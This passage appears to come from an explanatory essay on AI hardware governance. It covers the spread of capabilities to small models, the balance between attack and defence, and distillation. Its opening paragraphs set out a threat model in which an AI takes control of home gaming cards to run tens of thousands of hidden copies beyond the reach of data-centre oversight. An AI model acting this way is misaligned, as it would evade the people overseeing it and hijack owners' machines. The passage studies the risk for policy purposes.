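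There is much less evidence about running many copies. If a system gained control of 1 per cent of those 7 million cards, it could run about 70,000 copies. Each card has about a tenth of an H100's computing power, so together they would match about 7,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with around 10,000 H100s, but 70,000 home computers would not share a building or power supply that could be located. Even so, they would have only about 0.02 per cent of the computing power in the world's data centres.

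This calculation doesn't show whether an AI could take over that many computers, keep them without their owners noticing, or coordinate so many copies over home internet connections. It also doesn't show how much harm the copies could do. Barnett thinks releasing an autonomous AI model would be almost impossible to reverse. If that is right, keeping such a system out of data centres would limit its speed and numbers but wouldn't remove it.

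### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether danger depends on a fixed level of capability or on the gap between attackers and defenders. If one copy of a sufficiently capable model could help someone make a biological weapon, it matters little that the leading companies have better models. If the danger comes mainly from hacking, stronger models may be able to fix flaws before weaker ones find them. Pilz and colleagues accept that a lead helps little where attack is much easier than defence, and say that oversight of chips and defensive measures might both not be enough if models above a certain level can't be controlled at all.

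The positions also depend on how fast hardware requirements fall for dangerous tasks. At the densing law's rate, less than a year and a half would pass between a trillion-parameter model and an equally capable one that fits on a gaming card, which is little time to pass a law or replace insecure software. If requirements halved once a year, the gap would be more than four years. Nobody appears to have measured the rate for tasks such as designing a weapon or running a long cyberattack. The need for rare knowledge and many consecutive steps could make it slower.

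People also disagree about how much small models depend on large ones. If small models would soon stop improving without new large models to learn from, limits on the largest training runs would slow the spread of capabilities everywhere. If small developers could make most of that progress alone, the limits would mainly hold back the leaders and give everyone else time to catch up. The distillation experiments suggest that progress would continue but cost much more, though none tested what would happen if the most capable models stopped improving.
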